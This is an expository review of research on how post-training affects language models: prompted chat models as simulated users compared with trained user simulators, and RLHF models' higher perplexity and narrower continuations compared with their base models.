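Developers often test chat models in conversations with a simulated user, usually another chat model. Real users write short, untidy messages and leave out details, which is nearly the opposite of what post-training rewards.

In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) tested how well a prompt could make a chat model play the user. In the prompt, they gave the model a general goal, explained that users make typos, are lazy about typing and spread information over several messages, and warned it not to overdo this. They chose the prompt from several variants by checking how well each one helped models predict real users' messages.

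They compared the prompted models with models they had trained to predict the user's side of about 344,000 real conversations, including one that started from the base model Llama 3 8B and another from its chat version. The figures in the table are percentages, except the score for ending conversations, which runs from 0 to 100.

| | GPT-4o, prompted | Llama 3 8B chat, prompted | Trained from chat model | Trained from base model | Real users |
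|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of words in first messages | 74.4 | 81.3 | 89.0 | 94.6 | 94.0 |
| Words copied from the stated goal | 7.7 | 24.0 | 8.9 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| Ending conversations when users did | 1.4 | 3.5 | 57.0 | 63.5 | |
| Human-written, according to a detector | 3.3 | 0.2 | 56.5 | 80.2 | 90.2 |
| Staying in the user's role | 38.9 | 63.3 | 95.5 | 94.0 | |
| Sticking to the original request | 71.0 | 78.1 | 97.8 | 94.7 | |

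Researchers tested whether a model could stay in the role of a user by giving it a conversation in which the user asked a multiple-choice question and the assistant replied that it wasn't sure. The model then wrote the user's next message. GPT-4o slipped back into the assistant's role and answered the question about 61 percent of the time.

The prompt clearly didn't make these chat models behave like real users, but the study doesn't show that their base models would have done better without training. The researchers measured perplexity on real users' messages. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The chat model had lower perplexity than its base model in all eight comparisons, which covered two model sizes, two datasets, and prompts with and without the goal. On one dataset, with the goal in the prompt, perplexity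 was 48.1 for the Llama 3 8B base model and 21.4 for its chat version.

The base models may have needed a better prompt. It is suspicious that the 8-billion-parameter base model did worse on that dataset than a 1-billion-parameter one, although the two come from different releases. Still, these results show no base-model advantage for prompting to recover.

The base model's advantage appeared only after training. The version trained from the chat model kept to its role slightly better, but its messages scored as much less human on the detector. Post-training evidently had effects that this amount of further training did not remove. The detector is an imperfect measure here, because such detectors mainly recognize the style of assistants, and text can avoid that style without resembling a real user's.

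Naous and colleagues also used the simulated users in conversations about programming and mathematics problems. GPT-4o, as the assistant, solved 74.6 percent of problems when another copy of GPT-4o played the user, but only 57.4 percent when the user was the model trained from the base model. They consider the lower figure a more realistic estimate of GPT-4o's ability. On the mathematics problems, its score fell from 85 to 46 percent, but the trained user model's messages included only 76.5 percent of the information in the problem, compared with 97.1 percent when GPT-4o played the user. All of that information was necessary, so some problems may have been impossible to solve.

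Researchers still use the same approach as a baseline. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) applies it to newer models including GPT-5.6 Sol, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) argues that prompting chat models to play users moves their output away from human conversation, and that base models better capture the variety of human speakers. It also notes that a simulator can produce messages that each look reasonable but are too alike to represent a population well.

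With open weights, researchers could try a more direct prompt that ends with the marker that opens the user's turn, so that the chat model continues as the user rather than as an assistant playing the user.

### Predicting arbitrary text

The clearest loss is in next-token prediction, the task base models train on. In *Predicting vs. Acting*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) compared Llama 2 and OLMo base models with versions trained by RLHF. The RLHF models had higher perplexity on all nine collections of text tested, which included Wikipedia, scientific papers, recent BBC news and conversations with chatbots.

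The result for chatbot conversations seems to conflict with Naous and colleagues' finding that chat models predicted users' messages better. The two studies used different models, and the chat models in the later study had instructions about how users write. Scoring the same messages with the same prompts would show whether the instructions explain the difference.

Overconfidence alone can't explain the loss. In another test, models guessed the last word of a story passage, and the researchers counted how many wrong words each model ranked above the right one. This number rose from 7.6 for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model to 10.0 for its chat version, and from 6.2 to 8.6 for the 70-billion-parameter models. Adjusting the temperature would not help, because it doesn't change the ranking. The larger chat model's first guess was right almost as often as its base model's (66.5 percent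 against 67.6 percent), so most of its loss was further down the ranking.

The researchers did not try to recover the skill with a prompt. When they trained both kinds of model further on each collection, the base models still performed better. Sorensen and colleagues' retraining, however, closed most of the gap on free text, so further training can recover much of this skill, but nobody has shown that prompting can.

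A good first attempt would be to put a title, source and date before each document for both the base and chat models. If the gap narrowed, part of the chat model's trouble would be recognizing what kind of text it was reading.

### Do chat models keep fewer continuations open?

Li and colleagues suggest that the loss comes from a conflict between acting and predicting. A model has to allow for everything an author might write next when it predicts a document, but ruling most of that out helps it write a long answer. If each token has a 1 percent chance of being a serious mistake, an answer of 200 tokens has an 87 percent chance of containing at least one. A model that keeps to familiar phrases can plan around them and avoid much of this risk.

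Their samples fit this idea. They gave models 80 prompts and collected 100 answers to each. On average, the most common ten-token phrase appeared in about 60 percent of the RLHF models' answers to a prompt. Many answers to the same prompt shared several long phrases in the same order, with different text in between. The base models' answers showed no such pattern, even after the researchers adjusted the sampling so that both sets had a similar variety of short phrases.

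In the simplest version of the explanation, a chat model predicts human text badly because it spreads its probability over too few continuations. If so, it should give a meaningful probability to fewer tokens than its base model does on the same text. If it spreads its probability over just as many tokens and still predicts worse, something else must be wrong.

Li and colleagues counted the tokens that each model gave a probability above one in 100 million. The RLHF models had far fewer such tokens than the base models when continuing their own text, but slightly more when given human text. Because the threshold is very low, these counts don't show how the models divided probability among the most likely words. Together with the word-guessing test, though, the result on human text is evidence against the simple explanation that chat models predict it poorly because they rule out too many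 words. Their main problem on human text seems to be that they rank the possible words badly.

A narrower version still fits the evidence, in which the range of likely continuations narrows once the model is continuing its own writing. This would explain why chat models give such similar answers, but not why they are worse at predicting other people's documents. Researchers could test it with the texts from Reinhart and colleagues' study. If it is right, a chat model's continuation should be most like the author's in its first sentences and drift towards the assistant's style as more of the preceding text is the model's own. If the style were equally far from the author's from the first sentence, the model's own writing could not be the main cause.

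Li and colleagues go further and argue that a model of fixed size must give up some ability to predict to act well. However, Shapira and colleagues found that chat models predicted people's choices in one-shot games better than base models did, so training a model to act doesn't make it worse at every kind of prediction. The strongest evidence against a necessary trade-off would be a chat model that matches its base model at predicting human documents when given one prompt and writes good long answers when given another, because the same weights would then support both skills.
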